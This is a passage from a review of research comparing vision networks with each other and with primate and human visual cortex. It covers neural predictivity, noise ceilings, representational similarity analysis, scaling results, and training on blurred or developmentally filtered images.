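Even complete convergence would not show that the shared features are correct. Chen and Bonner give the example of several networks that all learn to count the red pixels in an image, a feature that would be universal among them but useless for almost any other task. Shortcuts in training data can also produce agreement, for example if many networks learn to label dogs by the grass around them. Networks are also known to share errors, since an adversarial perturbation designed for one network often fools others.

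The language models in Usama and Chang's study had more similar representations on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while other kinds of problem allow several. They did not test this explanation independently, but the result shows that similarity is not a reliable sign of success.

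Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to an old problem in philosophy. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or dimly lit horse". Neither knowing what activates the state nor finding the same state in a second network settles which it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, and whether this explains when the system succeeds or fails.

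Usama and Chang trained a linear probe to predict from one model's features whether its answer would be right. On other models, the probe did slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, with 66% accuracy compared with 62.9%. When they removed the relevant directions from a model's features, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. Models can evidently share information that hardly affects what they do.

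Networks may match human concepts because people selected the training data, rather than because those concepts reflect the structure of reality. People took the training photographs, chose what to put in them, and often wrote the labels or captions. An agent that learned mainly from its own sensors could end up with different categories. Comparing today's networks with one another cannot rule out this explanation, because almost all of them learned from pictures that people chose to take.

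## How well networks predict responses in the visual cortex

Two networks may have similar features only because they learned from similar photographs. A monkey's visual cortex did not learn from web photographs, so comparing a network with it is a more independent test. Researchers usually measure the match between network and cortex by *neural predictivity*, which is how well the network's features predict recorded brain responses to images not used to fit the prediction.

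### From features to a score

Researchers show the same $n$ images to an animal and to a network. Let $y$ be the list of one neuron's average responses to the images, and let $X$ be a table with a row for each image and a column for each of the network's features. The researchers look for weights $w$ that turn the features into the responses:

$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

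The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, 2,000 features could usually reproduce the responses to 1,000 images exactly, including their random variation, but would predict responses to new images poorly. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and predict the responses to held-out images. They usually try several layers and report the best one.

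Even a perfect model would make errors, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same image. The *noise ceiling* is the best score that this variation allows. Suppose a neuron's true responses to different images have a variance of 4, and the random variation from one showing to the next has a variance of 20. Averaging over 10 showings reduces the random part to 2, so the images account for $4/(4+2)$, or 67%, of the variance in the averages. If the network's predictions have a correlation of 0.57 with those averages, its corrected score is

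$$\frac{r^2}{\text{noise ceiling}} = \frac{0.57^2}{0.67} \approx 0.49$$

The network predicts about half of the *explainable* variance. If each image were shown only once, the ceiling would be $4/24$, or 17%, and the same network would account for 8% of the raw variance. Its corrected score would still be about 0.49. The correction makes noisy and clean recordings comparable, although the ceiling is uncertain when each image is shown only a few times.

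Representational similarity analysis, which Singer and colleagues used to compare photographs with drawings, measures how differently the network responds to the two images in each pair. It then correlates these differences with the neurons' differences for the same pairs, without fitting any weights.

Linear mapping and representational similarity analysis can give very different scores for the same network. Suppose a network has two independent features, texture and shape, texture varies ten times as much as shape, and the neurons respond only to shape. A linear map gives texture a weight of zero and predicts the neurons perfectly. In representational similarity analysis, texture dominates the network's differences between images, and if researchers use squared distances, the correlation between these differences and the neurons' is about 0.01. A network dominated by shape would score well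 on both measures.

The linear map therefore gives the same perfect score to two networks that represent images very differently. Real networks have thousands of features, which gives the map far more freedom to fit the neural responses. Representational similarity analysis is stricter, but it can penalise a network that has all the right features in the wrong proportions.

### The 2014 result

The approach became popular after Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) applied it to IT in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 computer-generated pictures of objects, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

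The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks. Networks whose features better distinguished the object categories also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for randomly chosen designs and 0.78 for designs that a search program had selected for categorisation. The best designs selected for categorisation predicted IT as well as designs selected directly for predicting IT.

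A larger network, selected for its ability to categorise a different set of objects, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model did. Its second-to-last layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7%, as one would expect if the network and the ventral stream go through similar stages. A hypothetical observer that knew every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did, so category alone does not explain the match.

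Yamins and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis and found a match close to the noise ceiling. However, they applied it to the neural responses predicted from the network's features, not to the original features, so the flexibility of the fitted map could still have improved the match.

### Whether more capable networks match better

The 2014 correlation suggested that progress in artificial intelligence would produce better models of the brain as a by-product. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that it no longer does. Some of their evidence comes from Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests networks on private data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Networks got better at predicting IT as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of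 the neural variance, but networks with higher accuracy predicted IT less well.

The same reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys that looked at different points in the same photographs. EVA-02, from the family of models that led on LAION-C, is more accurate than people on a relabelled version of ImageNet, but it predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

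*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes such recordings in more detail. Two monkeys saw only 14 pictures each, though at up to 256 positions, and the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces. Among 135 networks, one with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses no better than one with 74.3%. Results from so few pictures would be weak evidence alone, but the Brain-Score data, which came from other images, show the same trend.

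The remaining benchmark uses human judgments instead of neural recordings. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph that they considered most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared the highlighted parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best. More accurate networks matched them less well and often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

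If the wrong visual cues are the problem, training a network to use human cues should help. The 2023 study tested this on six networks by adding a term to the training loss that penalised differences between each network's map and the human one. These networks predicted the IT recordings significantly better than any others. Good recognition and a good match to IT are therefore compatible, but ordinary training does not reliably produce both.

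Released networks differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 of their own. They varied the design, the number of weights and the number of training images, and compared the networks with macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also measured behavioural match, which is how closely a network's confusions between objects resemble those of primates. With $C$ as the number of arithmetic operations in training, divided by $10^{13}$, the fitted curves are

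$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

These curves give the following values:

| Operations in training | Neural match | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural match levels off below 0.48, while the behavioural match keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf predict that it will become nearly perfect at large scales, but on their curve a score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations. They warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

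The match between networks and neural responses plateaued at about the same level across different designs, and it also plateaued when networks were trained without labels. Adding training images improved the match more than adding weights did. For the best match, a tenfold increase in computation should go towards about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

Increasing scale improved predictions of behaviour most, followed by predictions of responses in IT, V4, V2 and V1. Learning seems to matter least at the start of the ventral stream. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirms earlier findings that hand-designed filters for orientation and spatial frequency predict V1 responses much better than learned networks do. Ordinary training on labels raised the V1 score only modestly above that of a network with random weights,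 while adversarial training raised it significantly more.

A more optimistic result comes from human brains. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, length of training or type of image. They used linear maps to predict fMRI responses from eight people and MEG responses from four. All three factors affected the match:

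- **Training.** In the version with 7 billion weights, the average correlation between predicted and measured fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. The match with early visual areas developed quickly, while the match with prefrontal regions needed far more images.
- **Images.** Three otherwise identical networks learned from 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All became more brain-like, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched best, even in V1.
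- **Size.** Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. The version with 7 billion weights was not part of this comparison.

These correlations are low partly because they are averaged over much of the cortex and not corrected for the noise ceiling. The best single location reached 0.45. Some audio networks similarly predict activity in the auditory cortex. Predicting this activity does not make them good models of listening, since Feather and colleagues used metamers to show that audio networks can treat noise-like sounds as speech.

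### How the results on scale could fit together

The effect of size in the DINOv3 experiment is compatible with a plateau. Three successive increases in network size, each roughly fourfold, produced gains of 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. These gains were concentrated in higher regions, including prefrontal ones, whereas in V1 and V2 only the smallest versions improved significantly with size. The macaque experiments had no electrodes in prefrontal cortex, so they could not have detected most of this improvement.

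The measurements differ too. A network could get better at predicting the pooled activity that fMRI records without getting better at predicting individual neurons.

The remaining disagreement is whether the match with macaque IT levels off or declines. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks mainly on ImageNet and on EcoSet, a collection of about 1.5 million photographs of everyday objects. Many of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested had been trained with newer methods on far larger web collections. Some of those methods may favour cues that IT does not use, causing a decline that the controlled experiment could not show. But this is a conjecture, and Linsley and colleagues found that neither size, design nor training data explained how well the more accurate networks matched IT.

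"Behaviour" also means different things in the two papers. Gokce and Schrimpf compare which objects a network and a primate confuse, while Linsley and colleagues compare which parts of the image a network and a person rely on. A network could confuse dogs with wolves, as people do, but do so because of the snow in the background. The behavioural match can therefore improve on one measure while worsening on the other.

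None of these studies tested the same networks on monkey and human recordings of responses to the same images, which would be a direct test. For now, neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its size is a good guide to how well it predicts IT responses.

### Comparing a network with another brain

A corrected score of 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one brain predicts another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks against that baseline, using fMRI recordings from 10 people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With linear prediction, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost all of the 19 visual regions tested.

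This does not mean that the networks are more like a human brain than another human brain is. One person's recordings are poor predictors because they are noisy, while a network's features contain no measurement noise. When the researchers averaged nine people's recordings to predict the tenth person's, the human standard was substantially higher, and they think this may be a more meaningful target. With representational similarity analysis, they did not see the same signs that networks had reached the human level.

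Quite different networks also had nearly equal scores. Among the best were CLIP, which learns from captions, V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, and a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. To separate such networks, Höfling and colleagues tested how each one matches *all* the regions. If $M$ is the measure of similarity, $\phi$ is a layer of a network or a region of one person's brain, and $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_N$ are the regions of another person's brain, then the *alignment pattern* is

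$$\alpha(\phi) = \big[\,M(\phi, \psi_1),\; M(\phi, \psi_2),\; \ldots,\; M(\phi, \psi_N)\,\big]$$

The researchers correlate a network layer's pattern of match scores across brain regions with the pattern for a brain region. Suppose one person's V1 matches another person's V1, V4 and face region with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A network layer with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 would match V1 just as well, but the correlation between the two patterns would be zero, because the layer predicts the other two regions about as well as it predicts V1, while the first person's V1 predicts them less well.

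The brain patterns were consistent from person to person and distinct for each region, and no network fully matched them. V-JEPA 2 had the highest ordinary scores but did especially badly on this test, and it was no longer among the leading models for most regions. The main results use representational similarity analysis because linear prediction had already reached the human level almost everywhere.

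The test makes it harder for a network to pass just by having many useful features that a map can combine to predict any region. A network that resembles V1 should be worse at predicting regions that do more complex processing. But correlation measures only the shape of a pattern, so a layer with scores of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9 in the example would correlate perfectly with the brain pattern even though it predicts the face region almost as well as V1. A brain-like alignment pattern is therefore additional evidence of similarity, but not evidence that the network computes its features as the brain does.

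### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Researchers often treat the network that best predicts the data as the best model of the system that produced the data. Nobody can check this directly on a brain, because the correct model is unknown. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore created data for which they knew the correct model.

Researchers fitted a linear map from each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. They added enough randomness to make the networks' answers as variable as people's. Then they chose one network, used it to generate a new set of answers, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. The network that generated the answers should have predicted them best.

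Even with 4.2 million generated answers, the method identified the network that had generated them in fewer than 80% of the simulations. With 100,000 answers, it succeeded less than half the time. Picking a network at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the method does better than chance, but it still makes many mistakes. The mistakes were also systematic, with a version of CLIP often coming first on data that other networks had generated.

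Networks are hard to tell apart mainly because of the map that fits their features to human judgements. For a network with 2,048 features, the map has about 4.2 million adjustable weights, and it can rearrange the features until different networks make similar predictions. The networks whose features the map had to change most were the hardest to identify afterwards. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, so that all the maps were the same size, did not make the right network easier to identify. Allowing only simpler maps did, but all the networks then predicted human judgements less well.

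Avitan and Golan tested only behaviour, and they say their results cannot show how severe the problem is for neural recordings. A neural experiment provides many continuous responses to each image instead of a single choice, which may make the right model easier to identify. But real experiments are also harder because none of the candidate networks is the brain itself, so the best-fitting network may simply be the one with the most adaptable features.

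They suggest choosing images on which the candidate networks disagree. Such images could also help answer Bowers and colleagues' objection that researchers cannot tell from ordinary photographs which cue produced a match, and help test Loke and colleagues' claim that the cue is mostly texture.

### Which properties account for the match

A single score can also hide differences in which parts of a response are predicted well. Suppose a brain area's responses vary equally along two dimensions. Another person's brain might predict 70% of the variation along each, while a network predicts all of one and 40% of the other, so both average 70%. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) therefore measures how well a network recovers each dimension that reliably appears in human fMRI responses, and compares this with how well other people's brains recover it. This method revealed mismatches that the overall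 score had missed.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, asked what the dimensions underlying human and network representations mean. They used the human odd-one-out judgements in Hebart and colleagues' collection and 20 million simulated judgements from VGG-16, in which the odd one out was the object whose features differed most from those of the other two. They extracted 68 dimensions that predicted the human choices and 70 that predicted the network's.

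Two raters then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension. They described most of the human dimensions as semantic. Some of the network's dimensions were also semantic, such as "food-related" and "technology-related", but many were visual, such as "round", "green" or "stringy", or a mixture of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, and a separate analysis based on the meanings of words supported the raters' judgements.

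The networks therefore seem to give semantic dimensions less weight than people do. A linear map can hide this difference by increasing the weight of those dimensions until the predictions fit. However, the comparison is with people's judgements rather than neural responses, and people choosing the odd one out may think about what objects are for, which IT does not necessarily represent.

A network that matches the brain well may still cope poorly with unusual images. In a preliminary conference abstract, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the effective robustness of 70 ImageNet-trained networks with their representational similarity to human fMRI responses, measured without fitting a linear prediction. Networks that were more robust to changes in texture were more similar to V1 and V2, whether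 participants viewed natural or synthetic images. For V4 and IT, the link between similarity and robustness appeared only with synthetic images.

If this holds up in a full paper, the usual recordings of responses to natural photographs would be poorly suited to testing whether resembling the higher visual areas makes a network robust. The abstract does not report how strong the correlations were, and correlations alone cannot show that similarity to the brain causes robustness, because some kinds of training, such as adversarial training, may improve both.

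## Coarse input in early vision and its use in training networks

Training networks on blurred images might also improve their robustness and make their representations more like the brain's. ImageNet photographs are mostly sharp from edge to edge, while much of the signal that reaches the visual cortex is blurred, especially in infancy.

### Where human vision is coarse

According to *Mitochondrial Retinopathies*, each retina contains about 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and 3 million cones, which provide colour and fine detail. Their signals converge on only about 1.2 million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, so on average about 86 receptors share each fibre.

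Receptors share nerve fibres very unevenly across the retina. In the central fovea, at the centre of gaze, about 35,000 cones supply almost exactly as many fibres. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* suggests that the main circuit there transmits signals at close to single-cone resolution. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* reports an average peak density of 199,000 cones per square millimetre, and density falls sharply with distance from the centre. Further out, up to 200 rods can share one fibre. A person looking at a dog's ear therefore sees the rest of the dog blurred.

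*A Space-Variant Visual Pathway Model for Data Efficient Deep Learning* cites an estimate that the visual cortex would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to process the whole visual field at foveal resolution.

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave a more general reason for compression in 1961. His *efficient coding hypothesis* says that sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so two fibres that each reported one point would mostly repeat each other. If the two brightness values follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$, the information they share is

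$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 - \rho^2)$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, this comes to about 1.2 bits. If each value has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 3.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated. A fibre that carries the difference needs a much smaller range of signals for the same precision. Many ganglion cells similarly respond to the difference between the centre of their receptive field and its surroundings.

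Efficient coding does not by itself require blur, since the sum and difference of two values together preserve both. Pooling in the periphery loses detail but makes faint signals more reliable. Averaging the signals from 100 rods with independent noise reduces the noise tenfold.

Coarse signals may also help because they travel fast through the magnocellular pathway from the retina, which carries mostly coarse information. The neuroscientist Moshe Bar has proposed that this lets the frontal cortex form an early guess about the object, which then guides the analysis of detail. If so, coarse signals would be useful every time a person recognises something, whereas the experiments on networks mostly test whether coarse images improve what a visual system learns.

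Newborns do not see sharply even at the centre of gaze. Their acuity is worse than 20/600, meaning that from 20 feet they cannot make out details an adult with normal sight can see from 600 feet. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, summarise findings that acuity is close to the adult level by 6 to 12 months and improves until about age three. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences in brightness, is 50 times lower than an adult's at three months.

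A standard network receives every part of the image at the same sharpness throughout training, whereas human vision is sharpest at the fovea and blurrier in infancy. The retina also compresses the visual signal before sending it through the optic nerve, while the first layer of a ResNet-50 expands the 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph to about 803,000.

### The frequencies that people and networks use

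*Spatial frequency* measures how finely brightness varies, in cycles of light and dark across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, 28 cycles make bars 4 pixels wide, and 56 cycles make bars 2 pixels wide. Doubling the frequency raises it by one *octave*, so the width of a band in octaves is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{f_{\text{high}}}{f_{\text{low}}}$$

The band from 28 to 56 cycles is one octave wide, and the band from 7 to 56 cycles is three.

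Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies observers use to recognise objects. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort 1,100 grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 classes. Most of the photographs had noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. For each band, they found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer must depend on information in that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and took its width at half height as the width of the observer's *channel*.

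The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred somewhere between 28 and 56 cycles per image. People use a similarly narrow band to read letters, which surprised the researchers because everyday objects vary far more than letters do. The narrowest network channel, in a vision transformer, was 2.30 octaves wide. The widest, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was 5.98 octaves wide, so its highest frequency was about 63 times its lowest. Because the networks' channels were wider, they were disrupted by noise that was too fine or too coarse to interfere with the human channel.

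Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, stronger training widened the channel, which was already wider than in humans. The training protected the networks against tiny, carefully chosen changes but made them vulnerable to ordinary noise at more frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust, but this series does not support that for adversarial perturbations.

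The human figure is less exact than it looks. With noise bands an octave wide, the experiment could not have resolved a much narrower channel. Noise also shows which frequencies people depend on when the whole image is present, and they may be able to manage with others. Blurring an image with a Gaussian filter multiplies the amplitude of each frequency by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 \sigma^2 f^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels and $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With $\sigma = 8$ in a 224-pixel image, a pattern of 7 cycles keeps 29% of its amplitude, while almost nothing remains of one with 28 cycles. The human channel is then practically empty, yet people still recognise many of the objects.

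### Mixing blurred and sharp images

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks on grey ImageNet photographs. The first version saw only sharp images. The "weak-blur" version saw a mixture based on how often objects were measured to be out of focus in everyday life, with 69% of the images sharp and few of the rest badly blurred. The "strong-blur" version, meant to reflect the loss of resolution away from the fovea, saw equal numbers of images at five blur levels, with $\sigma$ of 0 (sharp), 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

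Both kinds of blur training improved the match with human fMRI responses, in early and later visual areas, to a mixture of sharp images, blurred images and images filtered to keep only fine detail. In recordings from individual macaque neurons, training with strong blur improved predictions for V1 and V2 but made no clear difference for V4 or IT. The monkeys had seen only sharp images, so blur training must have changed how the networks represent sharp images too. Blur training helped partly because standard networks distinguish images by fine detail better than people's early visual areas do. When photographs contained only high frequencies, different objects produced similar responses in those areas but clearly different ones in the standard networks.

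Blur training also improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Training with strong blur helped most with other kinds of blur, pixel noise, and damage such as JPEG compression. It did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. The benefit was still wider than the 2018 comparison of people and networks would suggest, because training on one kind of noise in that study barely helped with another. Blur removes much of the fine detail that pixel noise corrupts, so a network that has learned to manage without this detail loses less accuracy when noise is added.

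Protection against adversarial perturbations was slight. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 19.6%. The attacks on robust networks described earlier could change pixel values by 16 times as much.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, had reached a less favourable conclusion. They mainly studied AlexNet, trained on 16 classes with half the images blurred at $\sigma = 4$. They compared it with people on several kinds of altered photograph:

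- **Blur.** The network coped with a wide range of blur about as well as people did.
- **Single frequency bands.** It recognised images restricted to one band less well than people did, especially when only fine detail remained.
- **Missing pieces.** When grey squares covered alternate parts of a photograph, people lost little accuracy, according to an earlier study. Networks lost much more, and blur training did not help.
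- **Texture against shape.** Shape bias rose slightly but stayed far below the human level.

The researchers made the fine-detail images by subtracting a photograph with a 2-pixel blur from the same photograph with a 1-pixel blur. These images are strongest at about 34 cycles per image, within the band that people rely on most in the masking experiment. Blur training taught the network to use coarse information, but the network still could not recognise objects from that band alone, as people can.

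The two studies seem to disagree on shape bias. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time, which they regard as a large step towards human behaviour. But their weak-blur networks showed only a small shift, and Yoshihara and colleagues never trained with more than $\sigma = 4$, so the amount of blur probably explains much of the difference. Among Yoshihara and colleagues' networks, one trained only on blurred images had the highest shape bias but was the worst at recognising repainted photographs. This is another case in which a network can raise its shape-bias score by using texture less, without getting better at recognising shape.

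A further experiment tested whether tolerance of blur carries over to new categories. The network trained on sharp and blurred images of 15 classes but only sharp images of the sixteenth. It then recognised 19% of blurred images of that class, compared with 78% for the other classes and 6% by guessing. When eight classes had no blurred examples, accuracy on blurred images of those classes was 5%. This is no better than guessing, which suggests that the network had learned to rule out those classes whenever an image was blurred, because no blurred image in its training set showed them. People who learn a new animal from sharp photographs would presumably have less trouble recognising it out of focus.

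### Whether blur should come first

Infants see poorly at first and well later, and this order might matter. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the idea. Children born with cataracts in both eyes can have lasting trouble recognising faces as wholes if they have surgery late. The usual explanation is a critical period, an age by which the brain must have experience of faces. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that the trouble comes from starting with vision that is too sharp. A newborn who sees only coarse patterns has to combine information over large areas, while a child who first sees clearly at age four can rely on small details from the start.

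A face-recognition network trained on blurred faces and then on sharp ones developed larger filters and recognised faces over a wider range of blur than one trained only on sharp faces. The US National Eye Institute, which funded the work, said that children who have cataract surgery might benefit from a more gradual improvement in acuity.

In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) repeated the experiment with the same result, and added a network trained on blurred and sharp faces in random order. This network did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. They then trained two networks on mixed images for 500 passes through the data, but first gave one of them 250 extra passes on blurred faces. The network with the extra training did worse. Features from the sharp-only network were also more useful for recognising new faces than those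 from the blur-first network, even though the sharp-only network had smaller filters. The original experiment had shown that networks tested on blurred images benefit from training on such images, but it provided little evidence about whether the blurred images should come first.

Results from networks trained on objects support this criticism. In Yoshihara and colleagues' study, a network trained on images that gradually went from blurred to sharp was barely more tolerant of blur than one trained only on sharp images. Jang and Tong report from earlier work that such networks can recognise blurred objects at first but soon lose the ability once training moves to sharper images. Children evidently do not lose it, perhaps because blur never disappears from human vision.

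Starting with blurred images could still help networks learn from sharp ones. Jinsi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday object categories, starting with a blur of 5 pixels and removing it over the first 50 passes through the data. These networks became slightly more accurate on sharp images than networks trained on sharp images throughout, and the advantage persisted after fine-tuning on ImageNet. However, it appeared only with grey images, and colour images gave higher accuracy whether or not blur came first. The benefit also shrank when the researchers used a standard method for adjusting the size of the training steps. Infants distinguish colours much as adults do by 4 to 6 months, before their acuity has matured, so training only on grey images does not closely imitate their experience.

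### The developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated more of human development in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25, and altered each training image to match human vision at the network's simulated age. In the main version, one pass through the data represented two months of development.

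Acuity sets the amount of blur and colour vision sets how grey the image is. For contrast, a program splits the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)}$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest component. The researchers chose $\beta$, which sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$, which sets how fast it falls. With $\lambda = 100$, at a simulated age of 200 months and 90% of adult contrast sensitivity, the threshold would be one twentieth of its value at birth.

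To find out which of the three aspects mattered, Lu and colleagues trained networks in which only some matured and the others started at the adult level. Adults score about 0.96 for shape bias on the same test.

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour vision | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

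Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect, although earlier studies had concentrated on blur. The table comes from one network per condition, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large. The reason for the gap is less certain. In natural photographs, fine detail usually has much less power than coarse structure, so a threshold on power removes mainly fine detail and partly acts as a blur. The contrast limit also lasts longer because, as the researchers point out, contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. Acuity almost reaches the adult level after the first 6 of 150 passes, so the acuity-only network spent nearly all its training on fairly sharp images, much like the blur-first networks that gained so little. A fair comparison would apply blur for as long as the contrast limit.

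The network had a lower shape bias when the researchers presented the same alterations in random order instead of in order of simulated age. This does not contradict Katzhendler and Weinshall, who measured accuracy on faces rather than shape bias.

On a set of 1.5 million everyday photographs, a balanced version of the schedule raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. A milder version reached 0.70 and was 2 points more accurate than the network trained on sharp images. Human data determined the form of the schedule, but the researchers chose its strength in these versions by trying many values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the rate of ageing on a smaller dataset.

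They also tested the networks on scenes arranged so that the whole picture forms a hidden shape. Like the object anagrams, this test requires more than ignoring texture. The version with the strongest shape bias identified the shape in 36.2% of these pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs.

On the most severe corruptions, the balanced version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation. Blur training alone had not improved accuracy under weather effects. Under the strongest of three adversarial attacks in the study, accuracy rose from 11–17% to 32–40%. Adversarially trained networks did well against the same attacks, but they were about half as accurate as the balanced version under one kind of random noise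 and took 4.6 times as much computation to train.

### Networks trained to match the brain

Coarse input changes a network's features indirectly. Another approach is to train the features to resemble brain activity, which also makes networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. In the May 2026 preprint *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether this gain in robustness comes from a shift in the spatial frequencies the networks use.

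The starting networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs while matching their second-to-last layer to human fMRI responses from one of seven visual regions. Networks matched to later regions were more robust than those matched to V1. Control networks matched to random signals, or to responses to the wrong images, did not show the same gain, so the benefit depended on matching the brain's actual response to each image.

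To find out which frequencies each network used, the researchers computed adversarial perturbations for it and measured how their power was spread across frequencies. These perturbations are strongest at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. In the more robust networks, more of the power was in the human channel, between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation $\rho = 0.98$), and below 3.5 cycles ($\rho = 0.87$), while less was between 56 and 112 cycles.

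A correlation of 0.98 suggests that frequency is the explanation, so the researchers tried to produce the same shift directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept one frequency band intact and scrambled the phase of the others. Phase determines where the light and dark bars of each frequency fall, so scrambling it destroys the shapes in those bands but leaves their power unchanged.

The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but did not become as robust as the brain-matched ones. Favouring the human channel, with or without the lowest frequencies, made networks less robust than ordinary ones. Favouring low frequencies alone improved robustness slightly at best, although it shifted the networks' frequency use much further than brain data had. None of these networks came close to the brain-matched ones in similarity to the fMRI responses.

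Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like features. A dog's outline and a meaningless blotch can have the same spatial frequencies, so steering a network toward certain frequencies does not determine which features it extracts from them. They suggest, but did not test, that robustness depends instead on how the features separate categories, much as DiCarlo and colleagues describe the ventral stream as untangling objects. Their manipulation is also artificial, because infants do not see phase-scrambled images, so the results are stronger evidence against a simple account based on frequency than against benefits from natural blur.

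### How much of human robustness this explains

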